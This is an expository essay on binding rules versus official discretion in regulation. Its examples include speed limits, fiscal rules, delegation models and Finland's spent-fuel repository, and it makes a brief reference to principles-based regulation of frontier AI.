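# Binding Rules and Official Judgment in the Governance of Long-Lived Technology Risks

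## What separates a binding rule from official judgment?

A binding rule is a limit or formula, set in advance, that determines what an official must do when a stated condition is met. For example, a government may have to cut spending if the budget deficit exceeds a set share of national income, or a supervisor may have to step in if a bank's capital falls below a set ratio. Under official judgment, or discretion, the official decides after seeing the facts of the case. Every government uses both, often within one agency, and economists and lawyers have argued for decades over where each belongs.

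Choosing between binding rules and official discretion is harder when a technology can do harm long after its approval. A badly chosen parking rule annoys people within a week, but a mistake about buried nuclear waste may stay hidden for centuries, and by then nobody who made it will be around to fix it or answer for it. Over such long periods it is risky to rely on either approach, because a rule works only if the people who wrote it guessed right, and discretion works only if a competent and honest official is there when a decision is needed.

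### From "drive safely" to the speed camera

Montana has tried both approaches on its highways. After Congress repealed the national speed limit in 1995, the state had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars. Drivers had to go at a speed that was "reasonable and prudent" for the conditions. Lawyers call such a requirement a standard, meaning a general demand whose content is settled only when someone applies it. In 1998 the Montana Supreme Court struck down the law in the case of a driver ticketed at 85 mph. Neither the officer nor the state's lawyers could say what speed would have been legal on that road, and the court held that a driver could not be expected to know either. The legislature set a daytime limit of 75 mph in 1999 and raised it to 80 in 2015, according to *Reasonable and Prudent*, an article on speed limits from the engineering society STLE.

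Setting a numerical limit moved the judgment to an earlier date, since someone still had to pick 75. Traffic engineers often put the limit near the speed that 85 percent of drivers stay at or below, on the theory that most people can tell how fast is safe. Even so, states with similar cars and drivers have set different limits. By STLE's count, the top limit is 65 mph in five states and 80 mph or more in four.

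A speed limit binds drivers much more than it binds the police. An officer who clocks a car at 78 in a 75 zone can write a ticket, give a warning or do nothing. A camera that issues a fine at a fixed reading removes that choice. So a law can be exact about what the public must do and still leave the enforcer almost entirely free, as when a bank supervisor has precise capital ratios but no duty to act on them. A law is fully binding only when it narrows the official's options too.

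"Drive safely", the signposted limit and the camera are points on a scale, and a law can fall between them. It might, for instance, require safe driving and treat any speed over 75 as evidence of unsafe driving. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes the same scale in the regulation of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. The scale runs from a principle such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" to a requirement to test models for dangerous abilities by one named protocol. The paper adds that the right point may differ from one requirement to the next and may shift over time, so a regulator need not choose a single point for everything it does.

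### The six parts of a binding rule

Any binding rule has six parts, whether or not its drafters thought about all of them.

| Part | What it settles | In a speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | What the enforcer looks at | The car's speed on a radar gun |
| Threshold | The value at which a duty or consequence begins | 75 mph |
| Consequence | What must happen next | A fine |
| Enforcer | Who takes the reading and imposes the consequence | The police, then a court |
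| Way out | Which conditions suspend the rule | An ambulance on an emergency call |
| Way to amend | Who can change the rule, and how | The legislature passes a new law |

The quantity in a binding rule is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the harm people care about. Speed limits, for example, are meant to prevent crashes, but a 75 mph limit catches the alert driver doing 80 on a dry, empty road and misses the exhausted one doing 70 in fog. Lawyers call such a rule both overinclusive and underinclusive. Adding detail can reduce the mismatch, but it makes the rule longer and more confusing, and some mismatch always remains.

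Crossing the threshold usually triggers the consequence. What happens next depends heavily on who enforces the rule. Police can ticket a speeding driver, but a government that breaks its own borrowing limit may be the only body able to enforce it.

The usual way out of a binding rule is an escape clause, which suspends the rule under stated conditions and restores it when they pass. An amendment changes the rule permanently. Both let officials use judgment again, which makes many seemingly strict rules weak in practice. For example, a government that wants to overspend can avoid its spending limit if it also decides what counts as an emergency.

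How hard the rule is to amend also determines whether it is a precommitment, meaning a restriction on one's own later choices that is hard to undo. A smoker makes a precommitment by giving a friend a thousand dollars to be returned only after a year without smoking, but not by merely resolving to quit. Similarly, a legislature that can soon repeal its rule by simple majority has barely restricted its later choices, unless the embarrassment of repeal is a serious deterrent, as it sometimes is.

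One reason to bind officials with rules is time inconsistency, which means that the policy that is best to announce today may no longer look best when it is time to carry it out, even to a well-intentioned official. Another is capture, in which a public body's decisions come to favor those it regulates over the public. Lobbyists gain little from influencing a regulator who has no discretion, although they can still try to influence whoever writes the rule.

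### When a rule is worth writing

A simpler reason to prefer rules in some places and standards in others would hold even if every official were completely honest. *Rules Versus Standards*, by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992), distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a judge or agency gives a standard its content afterward. The distinction does not depend on complexity, since a rule can run to hundreds of pages and allow for many different circumstances, and a standard can depend on one simple fact.

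With the line drawn there, the costs fall at different moments. Rules typically cost more to create, because somebody has to do the research up front. Standards tend to cost more to use, because every person affected must work out what the standard demands, and every adjudicator must work it out again. Suppose a rule costs W₁ to write and A₁ each time someone applies it, while a standard costs W₂ and A₂. Over n cases the rule is cheaper when

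W₁ + nA₁ < W₂ + nA₂, which is the same as n > (W₁ − W₂) / (A₂ − A₁).

In a hypothetical example, a rule costs $1 million to write and $100 per case, while a standard costs $100,000 to write and $1,000 per case. Their total costs are equal at 1,000 cases. With 50 cases, the standard costs $150,000 and the rule about $1 million. With a million cases, the rule costs $101 million and the standard about $1 billion. Speeding is very common, which is why nearly everyone regulates it with a numerical limit.

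Kaplow also examined how the choice affects behavior. People are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires. Drivers can read a speed limit on a sign, but under a "reasonable and prudent" standard they have to guess what a court will later decide, and some will guess too high and others too low. Firms pose a related problem because they usually know better than the regulator what a precaution would cost them. If an agency decides what is "reasonable" case by case, a firm has a strong incentive to claim that safety is ruinously expensive, but it gains less from doing so once a rule has set a fixed number.

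When a hazard is rare, writing a rule takes more work than the rule saves, so a standard looks better. In August 2026, for example, Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, backed an operating license for the world's first permanent repository for spent nuclear fuel. Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026) reports that the agency and its outside experts had spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000. That is a lot of work for one case, but a detailed general code for judging such repositories would have applied only to that case.

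A rule can still be worth writing when the disaster it guards against is rare, as long as the decision it governs recurs. Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026) reports that the Finnish site will take roughly 3,300 copper canisters. The bedrock is chosen only once, but every canister has to be sealed, so the benefit of a fixed test for a good seal could far outweigh the effort of writing it. Most one-off projects have repeated parts like this, which suit a rule even when the project as a whole does not.

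Novelty favors standards for a different reason. The first term in the sum, the cost of writing a good rule, includes the cost of finding out what the rule should say, and for a new technology regulators may not yet be able to find that out, however much they spend. Schuett and colleagues reach this conclusion about frontier AI. They recommend starting with high-level principles (plus a few rules where the right practice is already clear), closely monitoring how developers comply, quickly building up the regulator's capacity, and moving toward rules later. Their stated assumptions include that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They accept that someone who rejects those assumptions might prefer a more rules-heavy approach.

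However, two items on their list fit poorly with the advice. Regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and developers' incentives differ from the public interest. An agency in that position is badly placed to exercise judgment, so the case for principles first depends heavily on the close oversight and rapid hiring actually happening. If they don't, the public is left with a vague standard that the companies interpret for themselves.

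### Risks that outlast the people who approve them

A long-lived technology risk arises when a technology brings benefits now but may cause harm after the officials, firms and even governments responsible have gone, so feedback arrives too late to correct the error. Nuclear waste is the clearest example, because people use a reactor's electricity as soon as it is generated, but the spent fuel stays dangerous for longer than any state has lasted.

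Finland's nuclear waste repository, which the waste company Posiva built on the island of Olkiluoto, illustrates the mismatch. Construction began 22 years before the government granted the operating license on October 22, 2026, according to eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026). Posiva had applied for a license running to the end of 2070. Niño's *Finland has granted the world's first operating licence* (2026) reports that the last tunnels are not due to be sealed until after the 2120s, so officials who are not yet born will oversee the end of the work. The waste must stay isolated for at least 100,000 years, and the license period Posiva requested covers less than 0.05% of that time.

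STUK proposed that Posiva carry out a first periodic safety assessment within ten years and update its long-term safety case once the system is running. These conditions are sensible, but a ten-year review can show a lot about lifting gear, seals and staff training and almost nothing about how groundwater will affect copper in the year 50,000. This weakens the usual argument for discretion, that the official sees the facts before deciding. The facts that matter most here will not exist for thousands of years, so an official deciding in 2026 works from a forecast, just as someone writing a rule would. Still, the Finnish process is about as good as discretion gets, with decades of preparation and a regulator that had time to think.

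The National Research Council's *Long-Term Institutional Management of U.S. Department of Energy Legacy Waste Sites* (2000) examined contaminated land left over largely from nuclear weapons production. The department estimated that 109 of its 144 sites were unlikely ever to be clean enough for unrestricted use across the whole site. It planned to contain the remaining contamination and rely on "stewardship", which meant fences, land-use restrictions, monitoring and record keeping, for as long as the hazard lasted, in many cases indefinitely. The council's committee found no convincing evidence that such measures are reliable over the long term, and noted that nobody had secured the money for them. It told planners to assume that many of the barriers and stewardship measures would eventually fail, and that much of what scientists then believed about how the waste behaves might be wrong. At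 several sites, contamination had already traveled farther than predicted.

Those were messy sites that nobody had designed for permanent disposal, so the committee's pessimism about barriers does not apply directly to copper canisters in old bedrock, but its point about institutions does. A rule requiring yearly fence inspections and a broad duty to keep the site safe would both need someone to carry them out in the year 2400. The committee wanted phased plans that managers revise as they learn, which favors judgment. But it also warned that without continued, adequate funding, even short-term effectiveness is in doubt, and a future legislature may prefer to skip a yearly funding decision.

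In *Governing long problems*, an interview by Maertens (2024), the political scientist Thomas Hale defined "long problems" as those whose cause and effect span more than one human generation, such as climate change, pensions and waste. The people who will suffer cannot lobby, because they do not exist yet. Action has to come early, when the harm is uncertain and few voters care. Institutions have to be "sticky" to have any effect, so they fall behind as the problem changes. Hale gave the example of the UN's climate institutions, which have never updated their 1992 definition of industrialized countries.

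These obstacles favor opposite approaches. If future victims have no say and the industry has a lot of influence, there is a strong case for binding officials now, before the industry starts to pressure them. But if institutions lag behind the problems they handle, a rule that nobody can change may end up guarding against the wrong thing. Almost every dispute about rules for long-lived risks is about whether industry pressure or an outdated rule is the greater danger in that case.

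### Four arrangements to compare

Hardly anyone has governed a risk for centuries, so there is very little direct evidence on how to do it. The useful evidence comes from four arrangements that have tried, over years or decades, to protect a long-term goal from short-term pressure.

Fiscal rules put numerical limits on a government's deficit, debt or spending. The European Union, for example, limits deficits to 3 percent of national output. The government bound by the limit often measures its own compliance, or at least has a vote on the penalty.

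A central bank's legal mandate sets a goal, most often low and stable inflation, and lets the bank choose the interest rate to meet it. Hale cites central banks and courts as "trustee" institutions, to which politicians hand long-term goals to insulate those goals from short-term pressure.

Fixed-formula payout trusts hold money for a long-term purpose and release a set amount each year, commonly a percentage of the fund's value. The managers may have wide freedom in investing it, but the formula sets how much they can spend.

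Discretionary regulators decide case by case whether a reactor, a drug or an aircraft is safe enough, usually under a statute that gives them a broad standard and extensive technical guidance. Most safety agencies, including STUK, work this way.

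## Why bind an official, and how tightly?

Kydland and Prescott (1977) argued in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that discretion can leave the public worse off even when officials are honest, share the public's goals and know exactly what their policies will do. Their argument therefore extends beyond corrupt or lazy officials, who should obviously have less freedom. It also doesn't depend on the premise of Milton Friedman's earlier case for rules, that governments know little about the timing and size of a policy's effects.

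Kydland and Prescott give the example of a flood plain. Suppose a country is better off if nobody lives there, but once houses stand on the plain, levees cost less than the flood damage they prevent. A government that decides after the fact will build the levees. People can predict this, so they move in, and the country pays to protect houses that should not have been built. A promise not to build levees would keep everyone away if people believed it, but they have good reason not to, since a decent government would break the promise as soon as families were in danger. Kydland and Prescott trace the problem to the lack of a law against building on the plain.

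This is time inconsistency, and it has a simple general form. Let x be what people do today, p tomorrow's policy, and W(x, p) the welfare that results. An official who decides tomorrow takes x as given and chooses p so that

∂W/∂p = 0.

An official who could commit today would also count the effect of p on x, and would choose p so that

∂W/∂p + (∂W/∂x)(dx/dp) = 0.

The two choices agree only if people pay no attention to future policy, which makes dx/dp zero, or if a small change in their behavior would not affect welfare. The choices can differ even if the official who builds the levee weighs the whole future correctly, because people have already decided to move in. People need only some idea of how officials respond to circumstances, not a perfect prediction of policy.

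Governments already accept this reasoning for patents. Once someone has invented a drug, the public would gain if every factory could copy it immediately. Yet hardly anyone wants to cancel patents for that reason, because future inventors would have less reason to invent if they expected to lose theirs. Legislatures fix the length of a patent in advance and stick to it. Kydland and Prescott's best-known application of this reasoning was to inflation, and it shaped the design of central banks.

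Discretion doesn't always end badly, though. *Discretionary Policy and Multiple Equilibria* (King, 2006) models the flood-plain story as a game with two possible outcomes. Suppose each family earns 10 and values a home on the plain at 1. Floods would cut the income of a family living there to 5, and a dam would cost every family 3 in taxes. A family that expects everyone else to stay away expects no dam, so it stays away too, since moving would leave it with 6 instead of 10. A family that expects everyone else to move expects to pay the dam tax wherever it lives, so it moves too, since it would get 8 on the plain and 7 elsewhere. Everyone then ends up with 8, when they could have had 10 if they had all stayed away.

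The problem disappears if there is only one family, because that family pays for the whole dam and can see that 10 is more than 8. So bad outcomes under discretion depend on people being able to pass part of the cost of their choices to others, as operators of dangerous technologies often can.

### The safety feature that the firm leaves out

A hypothetical plant needs a license. A safety feature costs 3 if the firm includes it in the design and 6 if workers have to fit it after construction. The feature prevents expected harm of 4 to the neighbors.

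Including the feature during construction costs 3 and prevents 4 of harm, so it is worth doing. Adding the same protection after the plant is built costs 6, which exceeds the harm prevented, so a regulator who wants the best for society will waive the requirement. The firm foresees the waiver and leaves the feature out. Society then bears 4 in harm instead of paying 3 for safety, so it is worse off by 1 than under a rule that nobody could waive. Under such a rule, the firm would pay 3 now to avoid paying 6 later, and the wasteful retrofit would never happen.

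The problem is hard to notice from inside an agency because an auditor who reviewed the regulator's waivers one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them.

The single firm here, unlike King's single family, does not bear the whole cost of its choice. If it had to compensate the neighbors in full, it would spend 3 to avoid paying 4, and no rule would be necessary. Hiriart and Martimort's *How much discretion for risk regulators?* considers regulators who know more than the legislature but are too friendly to industry. It concludes that they should have full discretion when the firm is solvent and only partial discretion otherwise. A firm that buries waste for 100,000 years will not exist long enough to pay for all the harm it might cause, so it counts as insolvent for this purpose even if its accounts look healthy today.

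The rule doesn't have to be perfectly credible. If the firm thinks there is a chance q that the regulator will insist on the retrofit, leaving the feature out costs it 6q on average, so it installs the feature whenever q is above one half. But some plants will lack the feature anyway, because the builders made a mistake or nobody knew about the hazard at the time, and a rule without waivers requires spending 6 on each to prevent a loss of 4. If these plants make up a share m of the total, the average cost under the rule is 3(1 − m) + 6m, or 3 + 3m, against 4 under discretion. The rule is therefore better only while m is below one third. A mature technology easily meets this condition, but a new one may not.

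The regulator can also avoid the dilemma by inspecting the design before construction starts, when insisting on the feature is still the right decision, or by waiving the retrofit and fining the firm more than 3 for the omission. A fine only moves money between parties, so even a regulator who cares only about the present has no reason to forgive it, unless the firm can't pay or the fine would shut down a plant that people need.

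### How much freedom to leave

The licensing case is easy in one respect, because the right decision is the same for every plant. More often the right decision varies from case to case, and the official knows more about it than the legislature does, so binding the official wastes that knowledge. Economists study this trade-off with delegation models, in which one party sets limits and a better-informed party chooses within them.

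Suppose a regulator decides how long each plant may run between inspections. The right interval, s, depends on how quickly the plant wears out, and is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 year. The regulator can see s, but the legislature knows only the range. The regulator is somewhat lenient and prefers an interval of s + b. Society's loss is the square of the gap between the chosen interval and the right one, so an error twice as large is four times as bad.

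With full discretion the regulator always chooses s + b, and the loss is b² for every plant. If the legislature fixes a single interval for everyone, its best choice is half a year, and the expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. A third option is a cap, c. The regulator then chooses s + b when that is below c, and c otherwise. The expected loss becomes

L(c) = b²(c − b) + b³/3 + (1 − c)³/3.

The first term comes from plants where the cap makes no difference, and the rest comes from plants where it binds. The slope of L is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. This cap is the best one for any b up to one half, and it reduces the expected loss to b² − 4b³/3.

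| Bias b | Best cap | Loss with full discretion | Loss with the cap | Loss with a fixed interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.160 | 0.075 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

With b = 0.2, the regulator lets every plant run about ten weeks too long, and the best cap is 0.8 of a year. If a plant needs an inspection after 0.7 of a year, the regulator would allow 0.9, so the cap halves the error. A plant that could safely run for the whole year has to stop about ten weeks too early, but without the cap the regulator would have let it run about ten weeks too long. A cap of 1 − b is the tightest that never increases the error for any plant.

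The cap prevents extreme leniency but not everyday leniency. It does nothing for the 60 percent of plants whose right interval is below 0.6, and these plants account for 0.024 of the remaining loss of 0.029.

When the bias b reaches 0.5, no useful discretion remains. The regulator wants an interval of at least half a year for every plant, even one about to fall apart, so a cap of 0.5 always binds and works exactly like a fixed interval. For biases between about 0.29 and 0.5, a cap is better than either full freedom or no freedom, but a legislature that considered only those two options would choose no freedom.

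Squaring the error penalizes an early inspection as much as an equally late one, which makes little sense for a dangerous plant. If society counts late inspections four times as heavily, the same calculation gives a best cap of 1 − 2b, or 0.6 of a year when b = 0.2, and discretion stops being useful once the bias reaches one third. The more harm leniency does relative to excess caution, the tighter the cap should be.

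Uncertainty about the right action favors looser limits. If the right interval could be anywhere from 0 to 2 years, the best cap for b = 0.2 would be 1.8, and the regulator could set the interval it prefers for 80 percent of plants. *Tying the Politicians’ Hands*, a study of how tightly a constitution should constrain elected politicians, supports the same principle that the less voters know about the state of the world, the wider the range of choice they should leave to politicians.

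### Where the bias comes from

The letter b can stand for present bias, as when a minister facing an election cares too much about this year's electricity and too little about an accident in twenty years. It can also stand for capture, as when a regulator has come to see things the industry's way. The best cap is the same in both cases, which is useful because outsiders often can't tell which problem they have.

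They may also not know how large b is. *Delegation and Discretion* (Armstrong 1995) considers officials who might or might not be trustworthy. Limits stop untrustworthy officials from doing damage, but they also prevent trustworthy ones from doing some good. The greater the risk of getting an untrustworthy official, the less discretion any official should have. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* shows that when large errors do enough harm, the best arrangement is a single cap for all officials, rather than a menu of terms that lets them reveal their type by what they pick.

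Even an unbiased official may need a cap. *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2003) studies a central bank that wants what the public wants. In each period, workers agree on wages based on the inflation they expect. The bank then privately learns something about the economy and chooses inflation. With wages already settled, it is tempted to boost employment with a little surprise inflation, and it can always claim that its private information justified the boost. In the paper's worked example, a bank with full discretion sets inflation too high by the same amount in every state of the economy, as the lenient regulator adds b to every interval.

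The solution also takes the same form. Society should set a maximum inflation rate and let the bank choose any rate below it. The cap should fall as the temptation grows, and the bank should have no discretion when the temptation is severe enough.

Athey and colleagues proved that in their model a more elaborate scheme only makes things worse, whether it allows the bank three emergencies per decade or supervises it more closely when it pleads special circumstances too often. The only way to punish the bank later is through worse policy, and the public suffers from that as much as the bank does.

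This result requires that the bank's private information in one period not help predict its private information in the next, and that the distribution of shocks meet a technical condition that normal and uniform distributions both satisfy. Athey and colleagues give examples where the technical condition fails and the best rule does depend on the bank's history. Even when both conditions hold, the cap should change with anything the public can observe. If the public later receives a reasonably clear signal of what the bank knew, a rule that takes account of the bank's record may be better. This is one idea behind escape clauses that require proof.

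The independence condition looks especially doubtful for physical hazards. A pipe that is corroding this year will still be corroding next year, so a regulator's past statements about it contain useful information. The case for a simple cap is therefore weaker for inspectors than for central bankers, though an inspector's record is useful only if someone eventually opens the pipe to check whether the inspector was right.

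### Limits that officials can break

Both models assume that the official obeys the cap. Halac and Yared (2022), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement*, drop this assumption, citing International Monetary Fund data showing that governments comply with their own fiscal limits only about half the time. In their model, a government that cares too much about current spending can borrow as much as it likes, and society can respond only with penalties. These penalties are limited in size and hurt society as well as the government, as a loss of confidence in financial markets would.

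They found that, for any level of borrowing, the government should face either no penalty or the largest one available. The best rule is a deficit limit with the maximum penalty for any breach, and when penalties are weak, the limit should be looser than it would be with perfect enforcement. This depends on a condition about how likely shocks of different sizes are, which many common distributions satisfy.

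The inspection example shows why a weak enforcer should set a looser limit. Suppose b is still 0.2 and the harshest available penalty imposes a loss of 0.09 each on the regulator and society, on the same scale as the losses above. If a plant could safely run for a year, the regulator wants to allow 1.2 years. Obeying the ideal cap of 0.8 would miss that by 0.4, a loss of 0.16, so the regulator would rather break the rule and take the penalty. The regulator breaks the rule for one plant in ten. Society's expected loss, including penalties, is then 0.040, the same as with no cap. If the cap is raised to 0.9, the regulator no longer gains by breaking it for any plant, and society's expected loss falls to 0.031.

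However, Halac and Yared find that when penalties are weak but extreme conditions are rare, society does better to keep the limit fairly tight and let the government break it in a crisis, provided it takes the full penalty. So a broken limit doesn't prove that the rule was badly designed. But if the penalty doesn't follow a breach, the limit will stop working in ordinary years.

The hardest of Halac and Yared's assumptions to believe is that society can commit to the penalties in advance, although carrying them out hurts everyone. A regulator who threatened to close a region's only power station for breaking a rule would face the flood-plain problem again, because by then the closure would do more harm than good. A penalty that a regulator will impose may be more useful than a harsher one that everybody expects to be waived.

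### Judging the action or the result

A legislature also has to decide what to limit. An instrument-based rule restricts what the official does, such as the interval between inspections, while a target-based rule holds the official to a result, such as the number of leaks. Central banks have the same choice between a formula for the interest rate and a target for inflation.

*Instrument-Based vs. Target-Based Rules* (Halac and Yared, 2018) compares the two kinds of rule in a model where an official gets an imperfect signal about coming conditions and then acts. The outcome depends on both the action and luck. The legislature can see the action and the outcome but not the signal. As before, punishments hurt both sides.

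An official who can predict conditions perfectly should be held to a target for results. The official will choose whatever action hits the target, so the legislature gets what it wants and never has to punish anyone. If the official has no special information, instructions are better, because discretion would be useless and punishing bad results would mostly mean punishing bad luck. Halac and Yared proved that there is a single crossover point between these extremes, so targets are better only if the official's information is precise enough. A more biased official needs more precise information before a target becomes the better choice. Harsher punishments favor targets because they don't have to be used as often.

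A rule that combines a limit on inspection intervals with a target for leaks does better than either alone. For example, the regulator might be free to allow any interval up to 40 weeks. It would be punished for allowing between 40 and 50 weeks unless leaks stayed below the target, and for allowing more than 50 weeks whatever the result. The 40-week limit would then be enough for most plants, and the target would apply only where the regulator claims to know that a longer interval is justified.

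The basic model allows only two possible signals and assumes that the official's bias is large compared with the difference between them, but the ranking still holds when signals can take any value. In the published version, Halac and Yared (2022) replaced the general model with one of a central bank and again found that targets do better only when information is precise enough. In an interview with Columbia Business School, Yared compared a target with something like a fixed exchange rate. He said that if those are the only two options, the US Federal Reserve should have a target because it is fairly insulated from politics, whereas a less independent central bank may do better with the latter.

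A target also works only if the result arrives while someone can still be held accountable for it. Inflation figures come out every month, but a waste repository may not leak for thousands of years. For harms that appear that late, the choice is between binding the official's instruments and setting a target for a proxy, such as how fast sample canisters corrode in a laboratory.

### Rules that reassure investors

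Rules can restrain officials who are too lenient, but they can also protect firms from officials who might become too strict. In *Rule versus Discretion*, Montagnes and Wolton (2017) study a firm deciding whether to sink money into a new market before anyone knows how harmful its product is. Regulation reduces the harm but raises the firm's costs. An official with discretion sets the level of regulation after the harm becomes known, whereas a legislature writing a rule sets it before the firm invests.

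Uncertainty alone does not make the rule better for the firm. In the main model, if some regulation is certain and only its strictness is unknown, the firm's expected profit is higher under discretion. As harm increases, the official tightens regulation by smaller and smaller amounts, so the average of a mild and a strict regime is lighter than the regime for average harm. Discretion also lets the official match regulation to the actual harm, so everyone prefers it.

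The answer can change when the firm doesn't know whether it will face regulation at all. If the product turns out to be nearly harmless, the official would ideally encourage production with "negative" regulation, but the lowest level available is zero. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the ideal level is −0.2 if the product is harmless and 0.4 if it is harmful, with even odds. Under discretion the firm faces either 0 or 0.4, an average of 0.2. A legislature choosing one level in advance would pick about 0.1, midway between the two ideals. The firm expects lighter regulation under the rule, so it is more likely to invest. If entry is expensive enough, this can outweigh the harm from having the wrong level of regulation later.

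Montagnes and Wolton illustrate this with fracking, the extraction of oil and gas by fracturing rock. Texas and North Dakota guaranteed by law that drillers would face no requirements beyond the federal ones, and drilling boomed. Ohio and Pennsylvania chose to monitor air and water before deciding, and drilling grew moderately. The comparison is only suggestive because the states' geology also differs, and Montagnes and Wolton call regulation one of many probable factors.

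They also found that appointing an official who is moderately more pro-business than the legislature is often a better way to reassure investors than a rule. Such an official will regulate lightly enough to attract the firm but will still respond if the product proves harmful. Once the firm has invested, however, the legislature will want to replace the official with a stricter one, so the arrangement works only if the official is hard to remove. This complicates accusations of capture, because the legislature may have deliberately chosen a regulator who looks too close to industry.

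Sunk costs can therefore tempt regulators to be too lenient or too strict. In the licensing case, the regulator was too forgiving because the retrofit had become so expensive. Here, a firm that can no longer leave may face tougher treatment than it would have accepted at the start. A legislature may want to promise investors that it won't tighten the rules and promise the public that it won't relax them. For a technology with delayed harms, the promise to investors is riskier because it prevents officials from acting on evidence that arrives late.

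### When the true state is not on the list

All of these models assume that whoever writes the rule knows the range of possible conditions. Kydland and Prescott deal with uncertainty in a footnote, by letting each decision depend on what officials observe. That works if the drafter can say in advance what officials might observe. Athey and colleagues give the economy's shocks a known distribution, and in the fracking model the harm is either high or low, with odds that everyone knows.

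In the inspection example, the legislature chose a cap of 0.8 years because it believed that no plant could safely run for more than a year between inspections. Suppose engineers develop a better alloy, and the right interval for new plants is now anywhere from one to two years. The cap then forces every inspection far too early, and the expected loss rises to 0.573, compared with 0.040 under full discretion. Before the change, the cap reduced the expected loss by only about 0.011, so a 2 percent chance of such a change is enough to cancel its advantage.

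A legislature that knew about the 2 percent would have set a higher cap. But if it cannot put any upper limit on the right interval, any cap could be wrong by an unlimited amount, whereas a regulator with a constant bias of 0.2 is never wrong by more than 0.2. Someone who cared only about the worst case would therefore drop the cap.

This comparison overstates the case for discretion, because it assumes that the regulator still knows the right interval exactly in conditions that nobody expected. An inspector who spent twenty years on the old alloy may misjudge the new one badly. The bias b could also rise just when the old cap becomes obsolete, because a new technology often brings new money and new lobbyists.

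The cap could also be too loose. If the new alloy wears out quickly and every plant needs an inspection within 0.2 years, the lenient regulator will never allow more than 0.4 years, so a cap of 0.8 years will never constrain the regulator. A plant that needs checking every two weeks will go about twelve weeks between inspections and still comply with the rule.

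## Do fiscal rules hold when they start to hurt?

Between 2004 and 2024, governments with a deficit limit exceeded it 47 percent of the time on average, and those with a debt limit exceeded it 44 percent of the time. *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports these figures, using the International Monetary Fund's database of fiscal rules. Governments keep adopting fiscal rules anyway. At the end of 2024, 122 economies had at least one numerical rule, more than twice as many as at the start of the century.

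Fiscal rules guard against a temptation much like the one in managing nuclear waste. Voters benefit from government borrowing now, while many of the people who will repay the debt are too young to vote or not yet born. But budget figures come out every year, so economists can soon check whether a government followed its rules.

### How a fiscal rule works

Over 100 countries limit public debt, usually as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), and about as many limit the budget balance, which is revenue minus spending in a year. A debt limit is closer to what people worry about, but exchange rates and interest rates can push debt up without any decision by the government. A deficit limit gives a finance minister clearer guidance for this year's budget. Most countries have several rules, and the average is 2.8.

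A simple deficit limit works badly in a recession. Tax revenue falls and more people claim unemployment benefits, so the deficit grows even if the government has done nothing new. The limit would then require cuts at the worst possible time, and in a boom it would permit a spending spree. Many countries therefore limit the structural balance, an estimate of what the balance would be if the economy were running normally:

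structural balance = actual balance − ε × output gap.

The output gap is the percentage by which output is above or below the economy's normal capacity, and ε is the effect of each point of that gap on the budget. Suppose a government runs a deficit of 3 percent of GDP while output is 2 percent below capacity, and ε is 0.5. Its structural deficit is 2 percent, so it complies with a 2 percent limit. If economists later decide that output was only 1 percent below capacity, then the structural deficit was 2.5 percent and the government broke the rule without knowing it.

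Nobody can observe an economy's capacity directly, and economists have no agreed way to estimate it. Some countries use statistical filters, while Chile and Colombia rely on panels of experts. So even a rule that looks mechanical can depend on someone's judgment, and a finance ministry that wants to spend more has a reason to be optimistic about capacity.

Independent watchdogs called fiscal councils can check such estimates. There were 54 of them at the end of 2024, but fewer than 40 percent of countries with fiscal rules had a council that monitored compliance. The councils' main power is to embarrass the government. In Britain and Spain, for example, ministers can go against the council as long as they explain why.

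Governments that break fiscal rules often face little penalty. In 2016, EU finance ministers concluded that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits, and then set both fines at zero. About 40 percent of countries with rules have a correction mechanism, up from 4 percent in 2000, which specifies what a government must do after a breach or as one approaches. Slovakia's is unusually specific. It freezes public sector wages when debt passes 53 percent of GDP and requires spending cuts at 55 percent. Switzerland records any overspending in a notional account, and if the shortfall exceeds 6 percent of expenditure, the government must correct it over the next three budgets. Many other countries require only that the government produce a plan for correcting the breach.

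### The pandemic and after

Before 2020, governments hardly ever used their escape clauses. In the 2010s, an average of 1.6 were active in any year. Then COVID-19 arrived.

| Year | Active escape clauses |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 52 |
| 2021 | 48 |
| 2022 | 38 |
| 2023 | 36 |
| 2024 | 10 |

Escape clauses were meant for emergencies like the one in 2020, when their use jumped, and Alonso and colleagues credit them with letting governments deliver emergency support. The 36 still active in 2023 are harder to defend, because lockdowns had ended in most of the world. However, many of those probably reflect the EU's single decision to keep its clause active for all members through 2023 because of the war in Ukraine. A more general weakness is that many clauses have no end date, and few governments have to publish a plan for returning to the limit.

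A government that exceeds a suspended limit has not broken its rule, and some limits only take effect in a future year. Acalin, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Fiscal Guardrails against Rising Debt and Looming Spending Pressures*, put average compliance at about 60 percent. The pandemic can't explain all of the noncompliance, because from 2009 to 2019 around 20 percent of advanced economies and 40 percent of emerging ones exceeded their deficit limits. About 60 percent of advanced economies and 40 percent of emerging ones broke their debt rules. Very low interest rates made borrowing cheap for rich countries, so investors did little to enforce limits that governments had failed to enforce themselves.

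Five years after the pandemic began, about 40 percent of advanced economies and 60 percent of emerging and developing ones still had deficits above their limits, by a median of 2.0 to 2.5 percentage points of GDP. With an overshoot of that size, a country with a 3 percent limit would have a deficit of 5.0 to 5.5 percent. IMF forecasts suggest that about half of the countries over their deficit limits in 2024 will stay over them until at least 2027.

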